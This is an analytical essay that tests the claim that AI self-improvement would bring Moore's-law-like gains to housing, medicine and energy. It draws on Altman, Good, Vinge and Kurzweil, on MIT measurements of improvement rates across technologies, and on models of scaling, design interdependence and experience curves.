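# Whether exponential improvement in computing would spread to other technologies once AI improves itself, and whether the change could be steered

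## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years. Computing grew cheaper at a similar pace for decades, while most other technologies improved far more slowly. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems may come to help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The gains might stay within computing, or they might spread to medicine, energy and manufacturing, which would then improve at something like the pace of chips.

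Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, put forward the strongest popular version of the idea. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) asked readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades, and said technology could deliver this. At that rate, a house that costs $400,000 to build today would cost $12,500 in ten years (1/32 as much) and about $390 in twenty (about 1/1,000 as much).

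He argues that labour is the main cost at many levels of the supply chain, and that AI will push the price of many kinds of labour toward zero. Suppose robots build a house on land the owner already has, using solar power and materials they mine and refine on site. The house then costs little more than renting the robots, and if other robots made those robots, renting them costs less too. He adds that a "recursive loop of innovation", in which smart machines help people make smarter ones, speeds everything up.

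This argument has a gap, because removing labour costs lowers a price only once. If wages make up 60% of the price of a house, free labour cuts the price by 60%, a little more than a single halving. The price then stops falling unless robots, energy and materials keep getting cheaper at the pace of chips. Altman himself makes a further exception for land. He expected the value of private land in the United States to roughly double in a decade because its supply is fixed.

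Altman put the claim more narrowly in *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), a seminar transcript from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. He said that the cost of *intelligence* would halve every two years, or every 18 months on another version of Moore's law, and that people could have twice as much of what they value every two years. The economist Anton Korinek, who chaired the seminar, pointed out that this means the economy would double every two years. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, replied that a haircut takes as long now as it did 300 years ago. He expected health care and education to lag behind computing because they need much more human labour and contact. Gale did not take the slogan literally, and thought Altman could claim victory if productivity doubled every four years in half of the economy, which would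 still mean growth of about 19% a year in that half.

The price of AI has fallen faster than the slogan implies. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. That figure covers only AI output, and builders and hospitals also buy many other things.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once a machine is good enough to design a better machine, an "explosion" will follow. He also argued that people will then hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines.

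Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) was more specific about the fields he had in mind. He expected an "explosive development in science", meaning development far faster than any science had ever seen. Medicine and information retrieval would make "giant strides every month", and the machines would design robots efficient enough to cause unemployment. He guessed this would happen in 1978. In a note at the end of the essay, an editor of the book in which it appeared objected that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good AI would need a very long time to make headway, and that human scientists might draw clues from experiences that do not translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, is weaker than the objection itself.

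In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the classic statement of the argument, Good (1965) considered a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought this would "transform society in an unimaginable way". But the argument covers only the design of machines. Extending it to medicine or housing requires the premise that a shortage of intelligence is the main thing holding those fields back, and much of the later dispute is about that premise.

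In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took for granted that rapid improvement would spread beyond computing. He held that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress as a whole speeds up greatly, so that developments people had placed "a million years" away would likely happen within the next century. He argued by analogy with the advantage humans have over natural selection, which must test each variation in the world, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations at far higher speeds would open up a comparable gap again. The analogy suits problems that can be solved by simulation better than those that require waiting for cells to grow or concrete to set.

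Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how it might fail to happen. Engineers would be unable to automate the growing complexity of hardware design, the performance curves would flatten, and the world would have very powerful computers but no runaway.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the broadest claim of the three. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he held that progress accelerates in technologies "ranging from electronic to biological", because people use the tools from one stage to build the next and put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limit, but he argued that another then takes over and the growth continues. He concluded that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.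 The figure follows from his premise that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the first decade runs at twice the starting rate and each later decade doubles the rate again, ten decades add up to 20,460 years.

### What growth rates do over time

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period, so the doubling time stays the same. It can be fast or slow. A technology that improves by 40% a year, close to the classic pace of Moore's law, becomes about 29 times better in ten years and roughly 24,000 times better in thirty. One that improves by 5% a year becomes about 1.6 times better in ten years and about 4 times better in thirty. Kurzweil's 20,000 years require only exponential growth of about 7% a year, which doubles a quantity every decade.

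In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Kurzweil believed he had found this in computing. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and reported a doubling time of three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time he wrote. Those doubling times correspond to yearly growth of 26%, 41% and 100%. The pattern, if real, applies to computers and doesn't show whether the rate of improvement in medicines or building materials also rises.

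### Why a feedback loop need not explode

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all rely on feedback: better technology helps people or machines produce still better technology. It is tempting to conclude that any such loop must run away. One equation is enough to see why it need not:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

Here S is the level of a technology, for example its performance per dollar, and dS/dt is the speed at which that level rises. The number β measures how much harder further progress becomes as the field advances, with research effort held constant. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, S^(−β), so the sign of β determines whether that rate falls, stays constant or rises as S increases.

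Take three fields that start at the same pace, one that would come to 40% a year if it lasted:

| β | Improvement after 5 years | After 10 years | What happens to the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (above zero) | 2.7-fold | 4.4-fold | Falls to about 8% a year by year ten |
| 0 | 5.4-fold | 29-fold | Stays at 40% a year |
| −0.25 (below zero) | 8.9-fold | about 1,600-fold | Keeps rising; S becomes infinite just before year 12 |

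The infinity in the last row means the equation no longer describes anything real, because energy, materials or some other constraint would limit growth first. When β is between 0 and 1, a better technology does speed up the next improvement in absolute terms, so there is feedback, but the percentage growth rate still falls because the difficulty of the work grows faster than the help the technology provides.

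The case that interested Good adds something. If the AI systems do the research themselves, the research effort also grows in line with S, and the right-hand side gains another factor of S:

dS/dt = S × S^(1−β) = S^(2−β)

The dividing line is now β = 1. The growth rate rises if β is below 1, stays constant (exponential growth) if β equals 1, and falls if β is above 1, even though the machines are improving themselves. The condition can also be stated in terms of the returns to research, r, which is the percentage improvement a field gains in the long run from one percent more research effort. In this simple model r = 1/β, so the growth rate rises when r is greater than 1. The model assumes that AI does all of the research and that nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, slows it down.

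Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, made the sceptical case in 2018 on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He observed that a savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially, yet nobody expects a wealth explosion from it. Computing power had grown about 60% a year, roughly ten billion-fold in total, but had changed society only gradually, because people value computing mainly for what they can do with it. Each doubling helps researchers find drugs or evaluate treatments, but health itself improves at a much slower rate, more like that of the savings account.

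Felten's other example was computer chess, where playing strength, measured in Elo points, rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, so that a machine's speed at improving its successor grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence, then intelligence rises barely faster than a straight line over time.

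The chess comparison depends heavily on the choice of scale. On the Elo scale, a player with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1. Every further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so linear growth in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Felten's example shows that Good was too quick to say that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it cannot settle how hard machine design is. Felten granted in the CITP post that nobody knows this for sure.

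### Three things that "spread" can mean

People who say that AI will bring Moore's law to other fields may have any of three quite different outcomes in mind.

AI could give another technology a one-off gain. If AI made screening candidate molecules almost free, and screening had been a tenth of the cost of developing a drug, development would become about 10% cheaper. Costs would then change at the same rate as before. The gain is permanent but does not compound. With a gain of this size, a field that was improving by 5% a year would be about 1.8 times better after ten years, instead of 1.6 times.

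Another is a faster steady rate. AI might add enough research labour to battery development each year to raise the improvement rate from 5% to 10% and hold it there. Batteries would then be 2.6 times better after ten years. After thirty years they would be about 17 times better, compared with 4 times at the old rate. Altman's claim about all prices halving every two years is of this kind, with a rate of about 41% a year for everything.

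In the last case, the rate of improvement itself keeps rising. This could happen if robots built robots and each generation were cheaper and better at building the next. If the rate began at 5% a year and rose by five percentage points every year, it would reach 50% in the tenth year, and by the end of that year the robots would be more than ten times better than at the start.

These outcomes can look alike over two or three years, since each begins with a visible jump in some measure. The one-off gain is also much easier to find evidence for than the other two, because the effect of making a single step cheaper can show up within months, while a change in a long-run rate takes years of data to confirm.

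### Foreseeing the change and directing it

Foreseeing the change is different from directing it. Foreseeing it means predicting which technologies will improve, how fast, and with what effects. Directing it means changing the order in which they arrive, or the pace. Astronomers, for example, can predict eclipses but cannot move them, while a government that funds vaccine research directs effort without knowing which candidate will work.

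Kurzweil, Vinge and Altman differ on how far the change can be predicted or steered. Kurzweil thought the trends regular enough to extrapolate for a century, but he also wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control". Vinge called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded", which rules out detailed forecasts. He believed that competition between nations and firms would defeat any attempt to prevent it, but that humans, as its initiators, could set the initial conditions. Altman described the coming changes as unstoppable and proposed steering their results through a yearly tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies and private land, paid out to every adult citizen. At the GovAI seminar, he said he expected AI development to accelerate, but that OpenAI considered a roughly constant rate of change better for the world because institutions would have time to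 adapt.

Vinge connected the two problems when he wrote that small things can trigger an avalanche, but it may not be clear beforehand what the right nudge is. Anyone who wants one technology to arrive before another needs some idea of how quickly each is likely to come and what it will do. Slowing all of them requires less foresight, though it gives up the benefits along with the dangers.

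## How fast technologies have improved, and where exponential trends ended

Past rates of improvement are a starting point for judging how soon a technology is likely to arrive. Most of the systematic evidence comes from Christopher Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his colleagues. They have collected performance records for about 30 technologies, some going back to the nineteenth century, and found that these improved roughly exponentially but at very different rates. They call this pattern the generalised Moore's law.

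### A century of information and energy

Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, applied to energy a method they had tried on information technology two years earlier. They tracked progress in three functions, storing, transporting and transforming energy, across all the devices that perform them, rather than in a single device such as the lead-acid battery. Most of their measures divide performance by a resource such as weight or money, for example watt-hours stored per kilogram or calculations per second per dollar. For each period they took the best value anyone had reached and plotted its logarithm against the year. On such a plot, exponential growth is a straight line whose slope gives the rate.

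Information technology improved faster than energy technology on every function. Calculations per second rose 37% a year between 1890 and 2004, and calculations per second per dollar rose 31%. Measures of storing and transmitting information rose 19% to 26% a year. Engine power per kilogram rose about 5% a year, and the energy that batteries store per kilogram rose about 3%. Among energy technologies, transmission lines improved fastest, with power multiplied by the distance it travels rising 13% a year. Over a century, 5% a year compounds to a 130-fold improvement, and 31% a year to more than 500 billion-fold.

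Of the 14 measures in the two papers, only engine power per dollar clearly levelled off. It hardly changed in the 60 years to 2002, when the data end. Koh and Magee suggest that improvements in fuel efficiency, noise and exhaust emissions may have made engines more expensive over that time. An exponential curve fitted to the whole series still gives growth of 6.4% a year and accounts for 74% of the variation, so a fairly good fit over a century can hide a stall that lasts for decades. Nintil's blog essay *No great technological stagnation* points out that some of the other energy trends may be flattening too, though its author sees no slowdown since the 1970s.

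### Rates for thirty technologies

In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) studied 28 narrower technologies, which they call domains, rather than broad functions. A domain is a set of products that do the same job using the same body of knowledge, so LED lamps and incandescent lamps count as two domains. In all 28, performance closely followed an exponential curve over time. Fewer than half showed an equally good relationship between performance and the number of patents in the domain.

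Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, published the data for these technologies together with two later additions, permanent magnets and hybrid corn. Their rates are values of k in the equation

Q(t) = Q₀ × e^(k(t − t₀))

where Q is performance and t is the year. The researchers often write k as a percentage, but it is slightly different from the yearly rise. For chips k is 0.363, so performance rises by e^0.363 − 1, or 44%, each year and doubles every 1.9 years, which is Moore's law. The table gives both figures for ten of the technologies.

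| Technology | Measure | Years of data | k | Rise per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical-fibre transmission | Bandwidth × distance per dollar | 1988–2002 | 0.651 | 92% | 1.1 years |
| MRI scanners | Image resolution per unit of scanning time and cost | 1980–2006 | 0.475 | 61% | 1.5 years |
| Processor chips | Transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 0.363 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| DNA sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 1970–2004 | 0.293 | 34% | 2.4 years |
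| Passenger aircraft | Passengers × speed | 1926–1975 | 0.122 | 13% | 5.7 years |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 0.095 | 10% | 7.3 years |
| Batteries | Watt-hours per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 0.070 | 7% | 9.9 years |
| Combustion engines | Watts per kilogram | 1896–2002 | 0.057 | 6% | 12 years |
| Electric motors | Watts per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 0.031 | 3% | 22 years |
| Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 1996–2015 | 0.012 | 1.2% | 58 years |

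Where a series was long enough, Triulzi and Magee fitted only the years after 1976. Koh and Magee measured the same quantity for batteries, watt-hours per kilogram, from 1884 to 2005 and found growth of 2.8% a year, less than half the rate in the table. Over the 34 years from 1970, batteries would become 2.6 times better at the lower rate and nearly 11 times better at the higher one. Lithium batteries arrived in the later period. The "constant" rate of the generalised Moore's law is therefore an approximation that depends on the starting year.

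The corn figure is at the low end of the estimates. Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017), in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, compared yields in patent documents with yields in state field trials and found annual improvement of 1.2% to 2.4%, depending on the source. They also note that average American corn yields more than quintupled between 1940 and 2015, which works out to a little over 2% a year. Even that is slow compared with chips.

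A medical technology can improve faster than processor chips, as MRI scanners have. But that rate measures improvement in the scanners, not whether patients live longer. Felten drew this distinction between computing power and health.

### Estimating the rest from patents

The 30 technologies account for less than 15% of US patents. In some large fields, including software and clinical medicine, people have rarely kept long performance records. To fill this gap, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) estimates improvement rates from patents.

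The researchers first sorted about 5.1 million US patents, granted between 1976 and 2015, into domains. Each patent carries codes from two classification systems, one American and one international, and they grouped patents that shared a code in both. For example, about 20,000 patents are in both the American class for internal combustion engines and the matching international class, and these form one domain. After dropping groups of fewer than 100 patents, they had 1,757 domains covering 97% of the patents.

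The next step was to measure how central each domain is. Patents cite earlier patents, so together they form a network, and a patent is central when many of the citation paths between other patents run through it. Some patents would score highly just because of their age or field, so the researchers compared each one with randomly rewired versions of the network. This gave every patent a score between 0 and 1. They then took the average score of the patents in a domain, X, and converted it into an estimated rate:

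k = e^(6.22X − 4.97)

The full formula includes a small statistical correction. Each 0.1 increase in the average score nearly doubles the estimated rate, for example from about 15% at a score of 0.5 to about 29% at 0.6.

The two numbers in the formula come from a regression on the 30 technologies with measured rates. Centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of those rates, so it accounts for about 64% of the variation. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) had earlier found a correlation of 0.76 across 28 technologies, using a measure of how often other patents cite a domain's patents in their first years.

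Triulzi and Magee list the measured rates beside estimates from a close variant of the centrality score. In 21 of the 30 cases, the estimate is within a factor of two of the measured rate. Some of the other estimates are far off: DNA sequencing was estimated at 12% and measured at 29%, hybrid corn was estimated at 5% and measured at 1%, and electronic computation was estimated at 102% and measured at 33%. Because the formula comes from the same 30 technologies, it will probably do somewhat worse on others.

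Allowing for that margin of error, fast improvement seems unusual. The average rate across the 1,757 domains is 19% a year, but more than 60% of them improve by less than 12.5% a year, and 83% by less than 25%. Only 201 domains improve faster than chips, and 106 of these are among the 174 domains in the computers and communications category. The 20 fastest domains all relate to software, and the fastest, client-server network management, improves by 229% a year. Among the slowest are mechanical devices for removing hair and wrinkles (1.9%), candles (2.8%) and handles (2.9%).

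Many of the fields that Altman and Good expected to change have improved at rates closer to that of candles than to that of chips. Singh and colleagues estimate annual improvement of 7% for pharmaceuticals, 5.6% for enzyme reactions that make or detect biological molecules, and 6.5% for drilling oil and gas wells. The number of patents in a field, a rough measure of research effort, explains only about 2% of the variation in these rates across fields. However, this comparison between fields doesn't show what would happen if one field received far more effort than before.

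The exact values of the highest estimates are not very reliable. No technology in the regression had a measured k above 65%, so an estimate of 229% is far outside the range in which anyone has checked the method. It would mean that network management gets almost ten times better every year. The same method gives three times the measured rate for electronic computation, so the software estimates are more useful for ranking domains than for measuring how fast any of them improves.

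### Trends that slowed, stopped or reversed

Processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip performs per second, is the best-known trend to end in computing. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971, and its Pentium 4 reached 3,800 megahertz in 2004, a rise of about 30% a year. By 2024, Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6,200 megahertz in short bursts, a rise of about 2.5% a year since 2004.

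Heat ended the trend of rising clock speeds. A chip's power use rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. For decades engineers lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so they could fit more transistors on a chip and run them faster without making it hotter. The IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues described this relationship in 1974. By about 2005 the transistors were so small that they leaked current even when switched off, and lowering the voltage further made the leakage worse. Raising the clock speed then made the chip hotter, and cheap cooling could not remove the extra heat. Transistors kept shrinking, however, so the number per chip continued to rise.

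Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster much earlier. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles an hour, and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, flew at 550 to 600. A Boeing 787 flies no faster today. Air resistance rises steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so going faster takes much more fuel. Concorde flew passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it carried only about 100 people and burned several times as much fuel per passenger as ordinary jets. The United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, which ruled out many potential routes for such aircraft.

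The aircraft series in the table stops in 1975, so it misses nearly all of this. Its measure, passengers multiplied by speed, rose 13% a year partly because aircraft became bigger. That growth has mostly ended too. The Airbus A380 of 2007 typically seats about 40% more people than the Boeing 747 of 1970 and flies at a similar speed, so the measure grew by less than 1% a year between them. Airbus stopped making the A380 in 2021 because airlines preferred smaller, more economical planes.

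American nuclear reactors at first became cheaper to build as they grew larger, but those completed in the late 1980s cost several times as much per kilowatt, after inflation, as those completed in the early 1970s. Safety rules changed while plants were under construction, particularly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so builders had to redo finished work. Delays added interest payments when interest rates were high, and utilities kept ordering different designs, which gave builders little chance to learn from repetition. Costs have remained high. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, at a cost of more than $30 billion against an early estimate of about $14 billion.

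The reactors work on the same principles as before, so physics does not explain this reversal. South Korea built a few standard designs repeatedly and avoided the rise in costs seen in the United States. The American obstacles were mostly in regulation, finance and the management of large building sites, and a better reactor design would remove only some of them.

DNA sequencing briefly improved much faster than Moore's law. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute's cost records, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and $7 million in late 2007. By late 2011 it cost about $8,000, roughly a 900-fold fall in four years, compared with a fourfold fall at the pace of Moore's law. By 2022 the cost had fallen to about $500, halving every 2.7 years, which is slower than Moore's law.

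The sudden drop in the cost of DNA sequencing came from a change of method. Older machines read a small number of DNA fragments at a time, while the new ones read millions side by side. Laboratories could make that switch only once, so further savings had to come from better chemistry, cheaper materials and denser packing of the fragments. One company, Illumina, also dominated the market for years, which probably weakened the pressure to cut prices. New competition may have revived the trend somewhat, as suppliers have advertised genomes for $100 to $200 since 2022. The fall after 2007 still looks like a very large one-off gain on top of a slower, steady decline. Anyone who extrapolated from the four best years would have expected a genome to cost well under a cent by 2022.

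### When a successor takes over

Examples like these test Kurzweil's claim that a new method takes over when an old one reaches its limit. He counted five successive methods in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to come next.

The record up to the early 2000s supports him. Koh and Magee's data on calculations per second cover all five methods, and a single exponential curve fits them well. They found similar successions in energy, where high-voltage direct current overtook alternating current at the top end of power transmission and lithium batteries overtook lead-acid ones in energy per kilogram. Progress in individual approaches sometimes levelled off, but the best available performance kept rising without an obvious pause.

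Since about 2005, Kurzweil's argument has held up for total calculations per dollar but failed for the speed at which a chip completes a single chain of steps. Manufacturers stack silicon memory in layers, but molecular circuits have not replaced silicon transistors. The industry compensated for the limit on clock speed by putting several processor cores on each chip and by making specialised chips that do many calculations at once. This works well for tasks that can be split into parallel parts, such as drawing graphics or training AI models. Programs in which each step depends on the one before have gained much less.

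Aviation did get a successor in Concorde, which was more than twice as fast as the jets it might have replaced, but too few passengers would pay for the speed. Kurzweil's argument assumes that a new method that is better on one measure will also be good enough on the others, which was not true of Concorde. For nuclear power, companies have proposed smaller reactors that factories could produce in series, but these have not yet proved cheaper in commercial use.

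Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, suggest that adoption of a new technology should speed up at about the time its performance overtakes the older technology's. They tested this on music and video by comparing how much of each a dollar could deliver over the internet and on discs sent by post. Both cases fitted the prediction, but both involve information, and internet delivery was improving very quickly.

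A fast-improving technology can take decades to catch up with a slower-improving one that starts far ahead. Koh and Magee found that the energy stored per kilogram was rising by about 15% a year in capacitors and 3% in batteries, but the best capacitors held only about a hundredth as much as the best batteries. If both trends continued, capacitors would need roughly 40 years to catch up. If batteries instead improved at their post-1970 rate of 7% a year, it would take about 60 years.

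People can also give up on a successor too soon. In 2005 lead-acid batteries still stored more energy per dollar than any rival, and Koh and Magee saw no consistent trend that would change this. Prices of lithium-ion battery packs then fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023. Such late successors make Kurzweil's argument hard to test outside computing, because he can always say that the next method has yet to appear. But a gap of several decades still matters to people waiting for the technology, even if a successor eventually arrives.

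### Which technologies and which measures count

The researchers used as many long, credible data series as they could find, so the 30 measured technologies are far from a random sample. People tend to keep such records for products that stay on the market for decades and for qualities that visibly improve. A technology that failed early or never got much better is less likely to have one.

A rough comparison with the patent estimates suggests that the measured sample leans towards fast technologies. Twelve of the 30 measured technologies, or 40%, have a k above 25%, compared with 17% of the 1,757 patent domains. The averages are closer, at 22% and 19%, but a few software estimates above 100% raise the patent average.

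Patents are also a selective sample, because they cover inventions and leave out most of the work around them. Building a house or running a hospital ward involves hundreds of patented products, but even if some of them improve quickly, the house or the care may not get cheaper nearly as fast.

Keeping only the best value reached so far introduces another bias, because a series of records can never get worse. If new nuclear plants cost more than old ones, the cheapest old plant keeps the record. Similarly, the retirement of Concorde would not change a series of record speeds. The method shows the best that engineers have achieved, but it cannot detect a reversal like the rise in nuclear construction costs.

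The choice of measure can also determine whether a trend appears at all. In *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021) looked for a measure of progress in exploring other planets and moons. The launch mass of spacecraft showed little or no trend, so they used how long each craft kept working. This doubled about every 7 years over the whole period, but only about every 17 years for NASA's missions after 1990. They plotted each craft by the year it stopped working, because plotting by launch year would have left out those still working, such as the two Voyagers of 1977, and made the technology of those years look worse than it was.

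Technologies often improve more slowly when the measure includes cost. In Koh and Magee's data, power transmission improved by 13% a year when measured as power multiplied by distance, but by only 4% a year when they divided that figure by the cost of building the line. The second rate is more relevant to whether electricity will become much cheaper, although Koh and Magee warn that their cost data for power lines are unreliable.

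Aircraft improved on other measures after their speed levelled off. New jets in the mid-2010s burned a little over half as much fuel per passenger-mile as those of the late 1960s, an improvement of somewhat more than 1% a year. Travellers who care about fares or emissions have good reason to say that aviation kept improving, even though passengers have been unable to cross the Atlantic in under four hours since 2003.

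## Why some technologies improve faster than others

Chips improved many times faster than engines or corn over the same decades. The causes are partly physical and partly to do with how companies design, make and study their products. AI could add a great deal of research and engineering labour, which would help much more with some of these causes than with others.

### Gains from shrinking

When engineers halve a transistor's length, width, thickness and voltage, four times as many fit on the same area of silicon and each one switches about twice as fast. The same silicon can then do about eight times as many operations per second without getting hotter. Each transistor also becomes cheaper, because the cost of processing silicon depends mainly on its area. These gains stopped coming together around 2005, when clock speeds also stopped rising.

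Computing gains more from shrinking than larger machines gain from growing. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) works out how performance changes with size in several technologies. The amount of computing that fits in a given volume rises with the cube of the shrinkage, so features 10% smaller give about 37% more. Blast furnaces improve as they grow because capacity depends on volume while cost depends mostly on surface area, but a furnace 10% larger in every direction gives only about 10% more capacity per dollar. Engines gain even less, because although a bigger engine loses a smaller share of its heat through its walls, its power per litre approaches a limit.

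Technologies that improve by getting bigger also run out of room sooner than those that improve by getting smaller. Between 1971 and 2004, Intel shrank the smallest features on its chips from 10 micrometres to 90 nanometres, a factor of about 110. Enlarging a half-metre car engine by the same factor would make it 55 metres long.

Houses can't get much larger or smaller, because their rooms have to fit people. Computing has no such limit, since a bit of information is just as useful when fewer electrons store it.

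Adding researchers can help find the next way to shrink a device, but it cannot change the geometry that determines how much the device gains from shrinking. Occasionally researchers can move a task to a technology that scales better, as they did with DNA sequencing after 2007. This works best when the task is handling information. A video call can replace a flight to a meeting, but a kidney for transplant still has to be physically delivered.

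### Parts that depend on one another

A change to one part of a product often forces changes elsewhere. A more powerful car engine may need a stronger gearbox and a bigger radiator, and their extra cost can cancel the benefit. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a simple model of this problem. A product consists of components, which can be physical parts or steps in a production process, and each has its own cost. A change to any component affects d components, counting itself. Improvement then proceeds by trial and error:

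1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find every component that depends on it.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them, including the one picked.
4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than the old total. Otherwise, discard them all.

Suppose a component can be redesigned without affecting any others, and each redesign gives it a new cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it now costs 0.1, one redesign in ten will be cheaper, and a successful one will halve the cost on average. At a cost of 0.05, only one redesign in twenty will be cheaper, so each halving takes about twice as many attempts as the one before.

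When a redesign changes several components, one bad draw can cancel a good one. The table shows how quickly the odds worsen.

| Components affected by each change (d) | Chance of success once costs are a tenth of their maximum | Cost fall per doubling of attempts | Attempts needed to cut cost another tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 50% | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 1 in 50 | 29% | 100 times as many |
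| 3 | 1 in 220 | 21% | 1,000 times as many |
| 4 | 1 in 940 | 16% | 10,000 times as many |

In the long run, cost follows a power law:

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component, and the table assumes γ = 1. If S is performance per dollar (the inverse of cost) and t is the number of attempts, the power law is equivalent, apart from a constant, to the earlier equation dS/dt = S^(1−β), with β = γd. Tightly connected designs are therefore one reason a field might have a high β.

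The number of components does not affect this long-run pattern. A chip with billions of transistors can improve faster than an engine with a few hundred parts if the chip's parts interfere with each other less. The engineer Daniel Whitney, whose work Basnet and Magee draw on, argued that parts generally do interfere less in devices that process information. Machines that carry power have parts that must match each other closely, and a single part often has to do several jobs to keep weight down. These machines also produce side effects, such as heat and corrosion, that take up much of the designers' time.

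In most products, some components are more interconnected than others. A component can become cheaper when engineers redesign it or any other component that affects it, so its progress depends on the easiest of these redesigns. The component whose easiest redesign is harder than any other's becomes the bottleneck. In one of McNerney and colleagues' simulations, one of the seven components came to account for most of the cost. The product then went long periods without progress, with occasional large drops in cost.

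More researchers can make more attempts, and AI might try huge numbers of designs in simulation. But if d is 4, even a thousandfold increase in attempts cuts the product's cost by a factor of less than six. Better researchers could achieve more than the model predicts, because its designers search blindly. McNerney and colleagues accept that someone who knows the science and history of a product should do better. Engineers can also reduce d by making parts more independent, though the physics of a machine limits how far they can go.

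The evidence for the model is still thin, partly because nobody has a good independent measure of γ. Basnet and Magee report that their own test with patent data supports the link between interactions and improvement rates. They combine that link with physical scaling in one formula:

k = K × A/d

The k on the left is a technology's improvement rate, as in the earlier table of measured rates. A is the strength of its scaling, about 3 for chips and 1 or less for engines. K is the growth rate of a pool of technical ideas that all fields share. New ideas come from combining old ones, so the pool grows exponentially as long as science keeps adding new basic principles and inventors make more attempts as the pool grows.

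If AI doubled K, every field would improve at twice its old k. Chips would go from 44% a year to 107%, while electric motors would go from about 3% to about 6%. So faster invention could spread to every field and still leave motors far behind chips. This prediction relies on the strong assumption that a new idea is immediately available to everyone. The formula also doesn't fully explain why chips have improved six or seven times as fast as engines. Scaling accounts for a factor of about three, so differences in d or something else must account for the rest.

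### Learning by producing

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane of a given design fell in a regular way as the factory built more of them. Workers became more skilled, wasted less material and got better tools. Later researchers found similar patterns in many industries, including ones whose designs also changed. Wright's law, or the experience curve, is the pattern in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production:

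C = C₁ × P^(−w)

C₁ is the cost of the first unit, P is the number of units made so far, and w determines how steeply cost falls as P grows. McNerney and colleagues report that cost typically falls 20% each time P doubles, which corresponds to w = 0.32. At that rate, the 200th unit costs 80% as much as the 100th.

Wright's law contains no dates, but it produces a version of Moore's law if production grows exponentially. After several doublings of yearly output, cumulative production grows at nearly the same rate as output. If that rate is g, then P = P₀ × e^(gt), and substituting this into Wright's law gives

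C = C₁ × P₀^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

Every factor except the last is constant, so cost falls exponentially at rate wg. If each doubling of production cuts cost by 20%, cost falls by about 11% a year when production doubles every two years (0.8^(1/2) ≈ 0.89) and by 36% a year when it doubles every six months (0.8² = 0.64). After ten years, the product costs about a third as much as it did at the start in the slower case and about a ninetieth as much in the faster one.

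Under Altman's slogan, house prices would halve every two years. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 20%, achieving this through experience alone would require the total number of houses ever built to grow about 47,000-fold in a decade. Such growth is possible only for products that start with little past production. An industry that has produced at a constant rate for 50 years needs another 50 years at that rate to double its cumulative production, which cuts its costs by less than 0.5% a year.

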